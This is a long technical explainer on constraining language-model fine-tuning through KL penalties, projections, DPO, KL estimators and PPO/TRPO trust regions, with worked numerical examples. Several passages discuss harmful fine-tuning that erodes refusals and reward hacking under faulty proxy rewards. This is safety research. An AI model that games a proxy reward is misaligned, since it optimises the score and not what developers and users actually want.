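# Keeping language model fine-tuning within acceptable behaviour: projection, KL penalties and trust regions

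## What it means to constrain an update to a language model

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already been trained. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to make a model better at mathematics or programming, or to adapt it to one customer's data. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. All of the model's behaviours share those weights, so changing them to improve one behaviour can alter others.

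Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety behaviour. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one pass over Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, raised a Llama 2 model's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) trained a small Qwen model to label the sentiment of sentences, but deliberately made half the training data harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of separate harmful prompts that drew a harmful response rose from 35% to about 55%.

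Methods for preventing this restrict the update. Some keep the new model close to an older one, and others limit what the new model may do. A method can ensure closeness without ensuring acceptable behaviour, or the reverse.

### Policies and fine-tuning steps

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a rule a policy and write it $\pi$. A policy over tokens is also a policy over whole responses, because the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

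$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Small changes in token probabilities compound over a response. If an update makes each token of a 200-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about seven times as likely.

A fine-tuning step computes a gradient, the direction of weight change that most quickly improves some score, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. In supervised fine-tuning, the score is the log-probability of example responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses and a reward function assigns each one a number. The reward function may be a program that checks answers or a second model trained on human preferences.

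Training rarely uses the raw reward. It uses the advantage, which is how much better a response did than the average. If four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the good response has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

$$L_{\text{supervised}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{examples}}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)] \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

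The supervised loss raises the probability of outside text, which the model may almost never have produced itself. The reinforcement learning loss reweights responses the model already gives some probability, and lowers a response's probability when its advantage $A$ is negative.

The sampling policy and the reference policy are both earlier versions of the model. The sampling policy is the version that generated the current batch of responses. Reinforcement learning usually takes several steps on one batch, so the model soon differs from the sampling policy. The reference policy stays fixed throughout training. It is typically a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

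### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Suppose a prompt asks for something the model should refuse, and the reply can start only with the token "Sorry", "Well" or "Sure". The sampling policy gives these tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After an update, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 0.5 has gone from "Sorry" to "Sure", so the total variation is 0.5. In general it is half the sum of the absolute differences, and it runs from 0 to 1.

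KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares probabilities by their ratios. It averages the logarithm of the ratio, weighting each token by its probability under whichever policy comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

For the example, this gives 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) = −0.251 + 0 + 1.075, or about 0.82 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. KL divergence is zero when the policies are identical and has no upper limit.

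KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the old policy first, the same pair gives about 0.70 nats. Penalties toward a reference policy normally put the new policy first. Lambert explains that the divergence then grows large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference put little. "Sure" is such a token here, and it contributes the only positive term in the sum.

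The divergence over a whole response is the sum of the token-level divergences, averaged over responses sampled from the new policy. A drift of 0.01 nats per token is hard to notice at any single token, but it adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

### Step, drift and behaviour

A developer can measure how far the model has moved since the last batch and since fine-tuning began. However, the distance from another model, including an earlier version of the same one, does not directly measure whether the model's behaviour is acceptable.

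The size of each step matters because estimates made from a batch of responses are reliable only while the model still resembles the policy that generated them. Total drift from the reference policy matters because people have tested that policy and have reason to trust it. Authors do not always distinguish the two, but Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) do so explicitly in *TROLL*. Their method keeps each update close to the previous step's policy and does not limit distance from a fixed reference. A behavioural limit concerns what the policy does, such as how often it opens with "Sure" when it should refuse.

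The three-token model shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose the upper limits are 0.1 for the total variation of a single step, 0.3 for total drift from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and 0.15 for the probability of "Sure".

| From last batch to now | Step | Drift | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.2, 0.55) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.05, passes | 0.50, fails | 0.60, fails |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.50, fails | 0, passes | 0.10, passes |
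| (0.15, 0.8, 0.05) to (0.1, 0.85, 0.05) | 0.05, passes | 0.65, fails | 0.05, passes |
| (0.66, 0.2, 0.14) to (0.62, 0.2, 0.18) | 0.04, passes | 0.08, passes | 0.18, fails |

The top row is the last of ten equal steps away from the starting policy. Each step has a KL divergence of at most 0.013 nats, and the ten sum to less than 0.08, yet the KL divergence between the first and last policies is 0.82. The divergences of individual steps do not add up to the total, so a tight limit on each step does little to limit how far a long run ends up from its starting policy. This matters because, as Lambert notes, many codebases for training reasoning models have switched off the penalty toward the reference policy.

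The policy that mostly opens with "Well" has moved further from its starting point than the policy that mostly complies, including by KL divergence (1.00 nats against 0.82). That distance is harmless if "Well" begins a polite change of subject.

Staying close to the reference policy also doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour when the reference policy is itself poor. Entesari and Fazlyab's Llama 3.1 model still gave harmful responses to 79% of their test prompts after a round of safety training. An exact copy of that model would have zero drift but would still exceed any reasonable limit on harm.

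### Penalties, constraints and projections

A penalty subtracts a term from the training score, usually a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. A large enough reward will outweigh it. For example, if the reference policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the third token is "Sure", and a faulty reward function gives 1 point for "Sure" and nothing for the others, then with $\beta = 1$ the policy with the best penalised score gives "Sure" a probability of 0.23. If the reward doubles, that probability rises to 0.45.

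A constraint divides policies into permitted and forbidden ones. Under a limit of 0.15 on "Sure", the best permitted policy gives it 0.15 whether the reward is 1 or 1,000. Below the limit the constraint costs nothing. One objective can hold both devices. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, train models to write database queries by solving

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[c_i(x,y)] \ge b_i \ \text{ for each } i$$

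where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $r$ is 1 if the query returns the right result, and each $c_i$ is 1 if the response passes some check, such as being a query that runs at all. They set every threshold $b_i$ at 95%. Training commonly handles such limits through Lagrange multipliers, penalty weights that it adjusts as it goes, so in the code a constraint may look much like a penalty. The difference is that the developer fixes the limit and the algorithm finds the weight, where with an ordinary penalty the developer fixes the weight and finds out afterwards what behaviour it bought.

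Projection enforces a constraint by replacing any point outside the permitted set with the nearest point in the set. Points already inside stay where they are.

These devices can act at different places in training:

- On whole responses, a penalty can reduce the reward, and a constraint can limit how often responses fail a check.
- On token distributions, Becker and colleagues project the model's probabilities for each next token back to within a set KL divergence of the sampling policy.
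- On gradients, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the ordinary fine-tuning direction with the closest direction that meets a condition on safety examples.
- On weights, the method in *SPARD* (2026) first makes the ordinary update and then checks the loss on a set of safety examples. If the loss is too high, it moves the weights by the smallest amount that would bring the loss back to the limit, on the assumption that the loss changes in a straight line.

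A guarantee about one of these objects does not automatically carry over to another. For example, a small change to the weights can produce a large change in the responses.

### "Nearest" depends on the measure

Suppose the starting policy is again (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the model must never open with "Sure". The 0.1 must then be divided between "Sorry" and "Well", and the nearest permitted policy depends on how distance is measured. By straight-line distance it is (0.75, 0.25, 0), which splits the 0.1 equally. By KL divergence with the new policy first, it is about (0.78, 0.22, 0), which keeps the old proportions between "Sorry" and "Well". By total variation, every way of dividing the 0.1 is equally near, because each moves the same amount of probability. With the old policy first, the KL divergence is infinite for every permitted policy, so there is no nearest one.

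Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a policy and discarding every response that fails a yes-or-no test gives the distribution closest to that policy in KL divergence, among distributions whose responses all pass. Filtering a model's output is therefore a projection, though it doesn't change the weights.

Which of two changes is larger can also depend on the measure. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a common one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The widely used algorithm PPO limits the ratio of new probability to old. By that measure the rare token changes more, because its probability rises a hundredfold while the common token's falls by less than a fifth. In absolute terms, however, the common token's probability changes about 19 times as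 much as the rare token's.

The choice of measure affects what a limit protects. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on a digit-recognition task and tested which measure best predicted forgetting, the loss of skills learned earlier. KL divergence, with the original policy as its first argument, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, total variation for 80%, and three measures of weight change for between 34% and 58%. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, while some small ones did. In their language-model experiments, KL divergence accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a looser link, a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. KL divergence looks like the best of these measures for predicting forgetting, but the evidence from full-sized language models is much weaker than the digit-recognition result, and forgetting a skill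 is a different failure from complying with a harmful request.

### The acceptable region in weight space

A limit on how often something happens is a linear constraint on the response distribution, so the acceptable distributions form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two acceptable distributions is also acceptable. For example, if two policies each open with "Sure" at most 15% of the time, then tossing a coin to choose between them for each reply also stays within 15%. The problem that Chen and colleagues pose for database queries is convex when solved over response distributions.

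Fine-tuning, however, changes weights, and the constraint is less simple when expressed in terms of them. In a two-layer model where the score for "Sure" is the product of two weights, for example, suppose a score above 1 is unacceptable. The settings (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both acceptable because they score 0, but the setting halfway between them, (2, 2), scores 4 and is unacceptable. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) gives a similar worked example for a small decision problem, in which the weights that meet a constraint do not form a convex set. Nobody can write down the boundary of the acceptable region for a real model with billions of weights, so a method has to approximate it near the current weights from a sample of prompts.

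In their landscape study, Chen and colleagues moved the weights of several models in random directions and found a wide basin: performance stayed almost unchanged up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave its safety score intact at a given scale of disturbance. When they searched for the worst direction, they found one in which every capability failed after a very short move. Fine-tuning falls between these two cases. Ten steps on harmful data destroyed the Qwen model's refusals, while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge remained largely intact.

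No single radius in weight space therefore works for every direction. A radius small enough to prevent an abrupt change in behaviour along the worst direction would also rule out nearly every harmless update, while a radius suited to a typical direction would allow that abrupt change.

There are three approaches to this problem. The first keeps the model close to a trusted one, because people have tested the trusted model's behaviour and a model with similar output will probably share it. The second takes small steps, so that every update uses estimates that are still accurate for the model being trained. The third states the behavioural limits explicitly and enforces them, but allows any amount of change within them.

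## The case for a KL penalty toward a reference model

A developer who penalises distance from a reference model does not need a list of bad behaviours. Lambert describes models producing nonsense, repetition, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters when training on a reward goes wrong. A developer could write a rule against each of these and would still miss other failures. The reference model rarely produces any of them, so the penalty discourages them all, including those the developer did not anticipate.

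Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty in an early paper on training language models from human feedback, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They asked people to judge only the style, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. After training on 5,000 human comparisons for each style, the model produced text that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

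Training uses a proxy reward in place of what the developer wants, and the penalty also keeps the policy where that proxy is most accurate. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses that the starting model wrote, so as the policy moves away from that model, the reward model has to score text less like its training data. One remedy is to keep collecting human judgements on the new policy's responses. Ziegler and colleagues found that this made no difference for the two styles but mattered for summarisation, and that it made the training system much more complicated. A penalty reduces the need for new judgements by keeping the policy closer to the responses people have already judged.

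The penalty would be useful even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward gives all its probability to the top-scoring response. A story-writing model trained only to maximise reward would write the same story every time. The penalty preserves some of the reference policy's variety.

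These arguments assume that the reference policy behaves well and that a policy close to it will too, which is a question for experiments.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

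The terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, turns them into a policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This formula gives the figures of 0.23 and 0.45 for "Sure" in the earlier example of a faulty reward.

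Suppose the reference policy gives its usual answer a probability of 0.99 and a rare answer 0.01, and the proxy reward is 0 for the usual answer and 1 for the rare one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rare answer's weight is 0.01 × e², or 0.074, and the usual answer's is still 0.99, so the rare answer's probability is 0.074/1.064, or about 7%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rare answer's weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰, or 220, and its probability is 99.6%.

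One point of reward multiplies the rare answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The two answers are equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.22. If the rare answer really is better, the weak penalty gives the better policy. If the reward model has scored it too highly, the strong penalty limits the mistake to 7% of replies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this second case in general and shows that the harm from training on a proxy instead of the true reward can grow exponentially with both the proxy's error and $1/\beta$.

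Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the penalty discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference policy without ruling any out. Only a response with zero probability under the reference policy would stay at zero whatever its reward.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how strongly the evidence favours it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the strength of the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds on the rare answer are 1 to 99. At $\beta = 0.5$, the reward multiplies those odds by 7.4, giving posterior odds of 7.4 to 99. Lowering $\beta$ makes the same reward count as stronger evidence, from a weak hint at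 high $\beta$ to near proof at low $\beta$.

If the reward is 1 for responses that pass a test and 0 for the rest, and $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the posterior approaches the reference policy with all failing responses removed, which is the distribution produced by filtering the model's output. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for whole sequences of steps taken by AI agents.

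On the Bayesian reading, the penalty is part of the developer's objective, which would have a degenerate solution without it. This reading also separates two ways training can fail. The target $\pi^*$ may be wrong, because the reward or $\beta$ is wrong, or training may not reach it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) counts this reading in the penalty's favour, because developers seldom want a model that maximises the reward, but adds that stopping training at a chosen KL divergence often works about as well.

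Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little help in choosing $\beta$. It also left unexplained a pattern that researchers had seen in training runs, where reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since derived the exact gain in reward at the optimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi^*)\big]$$

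In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the two divergences are 4.56 and 5.30 nats, so the gain is $0.1 \times (4.56 + 5.30) = 0.986$, which matches the rise from 0.01 to 0.996. When rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the square-root pattern.

### The same objective without sampling

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, aims at the same optimum without training a separate reward model and without generating responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start by solving the formula for the reward:

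$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

$Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real model. Human comparisons make it unnecessary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that a person prefers one response to another is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z$, and it cancels. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, what remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

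$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

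The reference policy influences DPO as much as it influences reinforcement learning. Suppose people prefer the rare answer to the usual one in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, DPO's optimum still gives the rare answer a probability of only 7%, because the reference favoured the usual answer by 99 to 1.

The equivalence applies to the optimal policy. The DPO loss compares probabilities only on responses in the dataset, so it does not measure how far the policy has drifted on responses the policy itself would generate. Standard DPO also uses the same $\beta$ for every pair. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) adjust $\beta$ for each pair in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* and report better results on general chatbot benchmarks.

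### Penalties and budgets

A developer could instead set a KL budget, maximising the reward subject to a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ from the reference policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain why this leads to the same policies as the penalty. When optimising over response distributions, expected reward is linear, the permitted set is convex, and the reference policy lies strictly inside it, so each budget that limits the policy has a matching $\beta$ that gives the same optimum. In the example, a budget of 0.077 nats matches $\beta = 0.5$, and one of 4.56 nats matches $\beta = 0.1$. Always giving the rare answer gives a divergence of 4.61 nats, so a budget above that has no effect. The argument does not carry over to optimising a network's weights, where the permitted set need not be convex.

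The matching $\beta$ depends on facts that the developer does not know before training. One is the scale of the reward, since if all rewards double, $\beta$ must double to keep the same budget. Another is how much probability the reference policy already gives to high-reward responses. On a prompt where the reference splits evenly between the two answers, $\beta = 0.5$ leads to a divergence of 0.33 nats, more than four times the divergence on the 99-to-1 prompt. Chance also affects the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

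Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a partial remedy that estimates the reward and divergence at the optimum for any $\beta$ before training starts. They sample responses from the reference policy, score them, and reweight them by $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate is less reliable when the penalty is weak, because it then depends on responses too rare to appear in the sample. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem when they tried to estimate the optimum at larger divergences. The estimate also describes the ideal policy, which training may not reach. In the 2026 experiments, models trained with PPO, DPO and GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, earned substantially less reward than the optimum at the same divergence. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to the optimum.

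### Estimating the penalty from samples

Computing the divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the tokens that the model has sampled. Three estimators are in common use. With $u = \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a sampled token, they are

$$k_1 = u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-u} - 1 + u$$

For the earlier policy that moved from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the KL divergence was 0.82 nats, and the estimators give these values:

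| Sampled token | Reference probability | New probability | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.25 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| "Well" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sure" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.79 | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Average over the new policy | | | 0.82 | 1.12 | 0.82 |

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ are right on average, and $k_2$ is too high here. Individual values of $k_1$ vary more than those of $k_3$ and can be negative, so $k_3$ looks like the best choice for measuring divergence. But training needs its gradient, and an accurate estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient.

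A change in the weights affects the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each token and how often the policy samples that token. If the estimate is a term in the loss, the software differentiates it only on the tokens already sampled, so the gradient omits the change in sampling. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out how this affects each estimator. The gradient of $k_1$ averages to zero, so using it as a loss adds noise without restraining the policy. The gradient of $k_2$ is correct on average for a single token, even though the value of $k_2$ is biased. The gradient of $k_3$ averages to that of the divergence with the reference policy as the first argument.

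The alternative is to subtract the penalty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each token's reward includes its own share of the penalty and the reward model's score is added at the end of the response. Reinforcement learning then raises or lowers the probability of sampling each token according to its reward, which accounts for the part of the penalty's gradient that comes from changes in sampling. For $k_1$ the other part averages to zero, so putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient.

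Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these choices by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With $k_1$ in the loss, many runs became unstable. With $k_3$ in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$ they tried. Both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss trained stably, and $k_1$ in the reward produced better results on every task. For the Qwen model at $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

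A token also affects the divergence on later tokens. If a reply opens with "Sure", the policy may diverge far from the reference in the rest of the reply, and a loss that treats each token separately ignores this. Tang and Munos correct for it by weighting each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the log-ratios of earlier tokens can be left out because their contribution to the gradient averages to zero.

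### Which policy comes first

The penalty is usually the reverse KL divergence, which puts the new policy first. Putting $k_3$ in the loss changes it to the forward KL divergence, which puts the reference first and heavily penalises a policy for assigning very low probability to responses that are likely under the reference.

The two have different optima. Tang and Munos give the optimum under a forward KL penalty as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the answers with reference probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the probability of the rare answer becomes:

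| $\beta$ | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, a developer who expects the rare answer in 7% of replies, as reverse KL would give, could get it in half of them under forward KL. With a weak penalty, forward KL keeps the usual answer at 10%, while reverse KL leaves it at less than 0.5%. The same value of $\beta$ may therefore have quite different effects in different codebases.

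Reusing a batch for several updates causes a further problem, because the sampled tokens come from an older policy and the current policy may have made some of them very unlikely. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the gradient of $k_3$ gives such tokens very large weights. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.0001, the weight is about 1,000. DeepSeek multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, which removes the bias and the extreme weights.

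Others change the estimator instead. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that $k_1$ and $k_3$ were unstable and $k_2$ stayed smooth in models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. The probability of a response is hard to estimate in those models, and the exponential in $k_3$ magnifies the errors.

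### Adjusting β and moving the reference

Ziegler and colleagues dealt with the unpredictable effect of $\beta$ by changing it during training. They chose a target divergence $D^*$, compared it with the measured divergence $D$, and updated the coefficient:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}, \qquad e = \frac{D}{D^*} - 1 \ \text{ (kept between } -0.2 \text{ and } 0.2\text{)}$$

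If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, the relative error is 0.5. The rule caps this at 0.2 and raises $\beta$ by 2%. $\beta$ keeps rising while the divergence stays above the target, so the penalty works much like a KL budget. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 10 nats for the cheerful style and 6 for the descriptive one. Lambert says in his 2026 *Lecture 10* that developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed $\beta$, or to none.

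A developer can also use reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy, but this gives up much of the protection against total drift. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first produces $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ before normalisation, and each later round multiplies the result by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $i$ rounds, the policy is the same as after one round with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. In the running example, five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ raise the probability of the rare answer from 1% to 99.6%, as would a single round at $\beta = 0.1$.

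Resetting the reference model during training can improve results. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62% to 78%. Lowering a fixed $\beta$ did not achieve the same result, so the path training takes matters as well as the optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to longer training in regions where small changes in the policy do not change the reward sharply and where the reward model is more accurate. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well without resets, and on a broader set of instructions resets beat a fixed reference at only one of three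 model sizes.

*EMA Policy Gradient* replaces sudden resets with gradual movement, using a moving average of the policy as the anchor.

### Who still uses the penalty

According to Lambert's book, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used a KL penalty as of 2026. But many developers of open-weight models have dropped the penalty for tasks with checkable rewards, such as mathematics and programming.

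DeepSeek-V3.2 falls between the two. Its developers train reasoning, agent tasks and general helpfulness in one stage. Programs check the reasoning and agent tasks, and a reward model grades the rest. The developers keep the penalty in the objective but vary its strength by domain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo removed the KL penalty, and that the Kimi team kept it in 2025 for stability. According to Lambert, GLM-5 also omits it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. The two accounts of Kimi may refer to different models.

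Developers have several reasons for dropping the KL penalty. Lambert notes that a program that checks a final answer is much harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to keep the fine-tuned model near the data a reward model was trained on. The penalty can also slow learning. Ackermann and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with a rule-based reward, and it reached 52% accuracy without the penalty and 44% with it. For a model three times the size, the difference was only half a percentage point, and when a language model graded the answers instead, the penalty helped at both sizes. The penalty also requires scoring every response with a second model, which takes more compute.

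Lambert and his colleagues trained an agent called TMax to work in a computer terminal. They found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero in the final recipe. Training became less stable when tasks took more than ten turns, but there was no instability when they took fewer than five. Lambert attributes the instability to drift from the sampling policy, which can grow while the model is still close to its starting point.

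## The case for limiting each step: TRPO, PPO and their successors

Responses sampled from a policy are evidence about that policy and others close to it. Researchers who limit each step therefore argue for changing the model a little, generating new responses with the changed model, and repeating. They call the set of policies within the permitted distance of the one that generated the responses the trust region.

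Suppose a reply has two parts, the model writes each part in metric or imperial units, and the reward is 1 if the units match. The sampling policy uses metric units in 40% of first parts and 60% of second parts, and it chooses the units for each part independently, so 48% of replies match. Writing every first part in metric units would raise the match rate by 12 percentage points, to 60%, because 60% of second parts are metric. Writing every second part in imperial units would raise it by the same amount, because 60% of first parts are imperial. Making both changes would lower the match rate to zero, because every reply would have a metric first part and an imperial second part.

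A short step in the same direction does help. If the step makes first parts metric 45% of the time and second parts 55%, adding the separate gains gives a predicted match rate of 50%, close to the true rate of 49.5%.

### The improvement bound

Adding up the gains from separate changes gives the surrogate objective. For a language model it is

$$L_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(y)\sum_{t}\left(\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)} - 1\right)\right]$$

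where $\mu$ is the sampling policy, $\pi$ the new policy, $R(y)$ the reward, and $s_t$ the prompt together with the tokens before position $t$. Each term changes the probability of one token and leaves the rest of the response to the sampling policy.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on how wrong this estimate can be. Their version covers tasks that discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Language model training usually has no discount, and with $\gamma = 1$ their error term is infinite. Qi and colleagues derived a version for responses of up to $T$ tokens:

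$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L_\mu(\pi) - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

$J$ is the expected reward, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D$ is the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context.

The error term contains $D^2$ because the surrogate is exact for a change at one position and has an error only when changes at two positions interact. If both policies draw tokens using the same random numbers, the draws can be arranged so that the policies disagree at any one position with probability at most $D$. They then disagree at two given positions with probability at most $D^2$, and a response has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of positions. In the example with units, $T$ is 2. The large step has a $D$ of 0.6, an error term of 1.44 and an actual error of 0.72. The short step has a $D$ of 0.05, an error term of 0.01 and an actual error of 0.005.

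As a step gets shorter, the predicted gain shrinks in proportion to $D$ and the error term shrinks in proportion to $D^2$. If the step is in an improving direction and short enough, the predicted gain therefore exceeds the error term, so the expected reward must rise.

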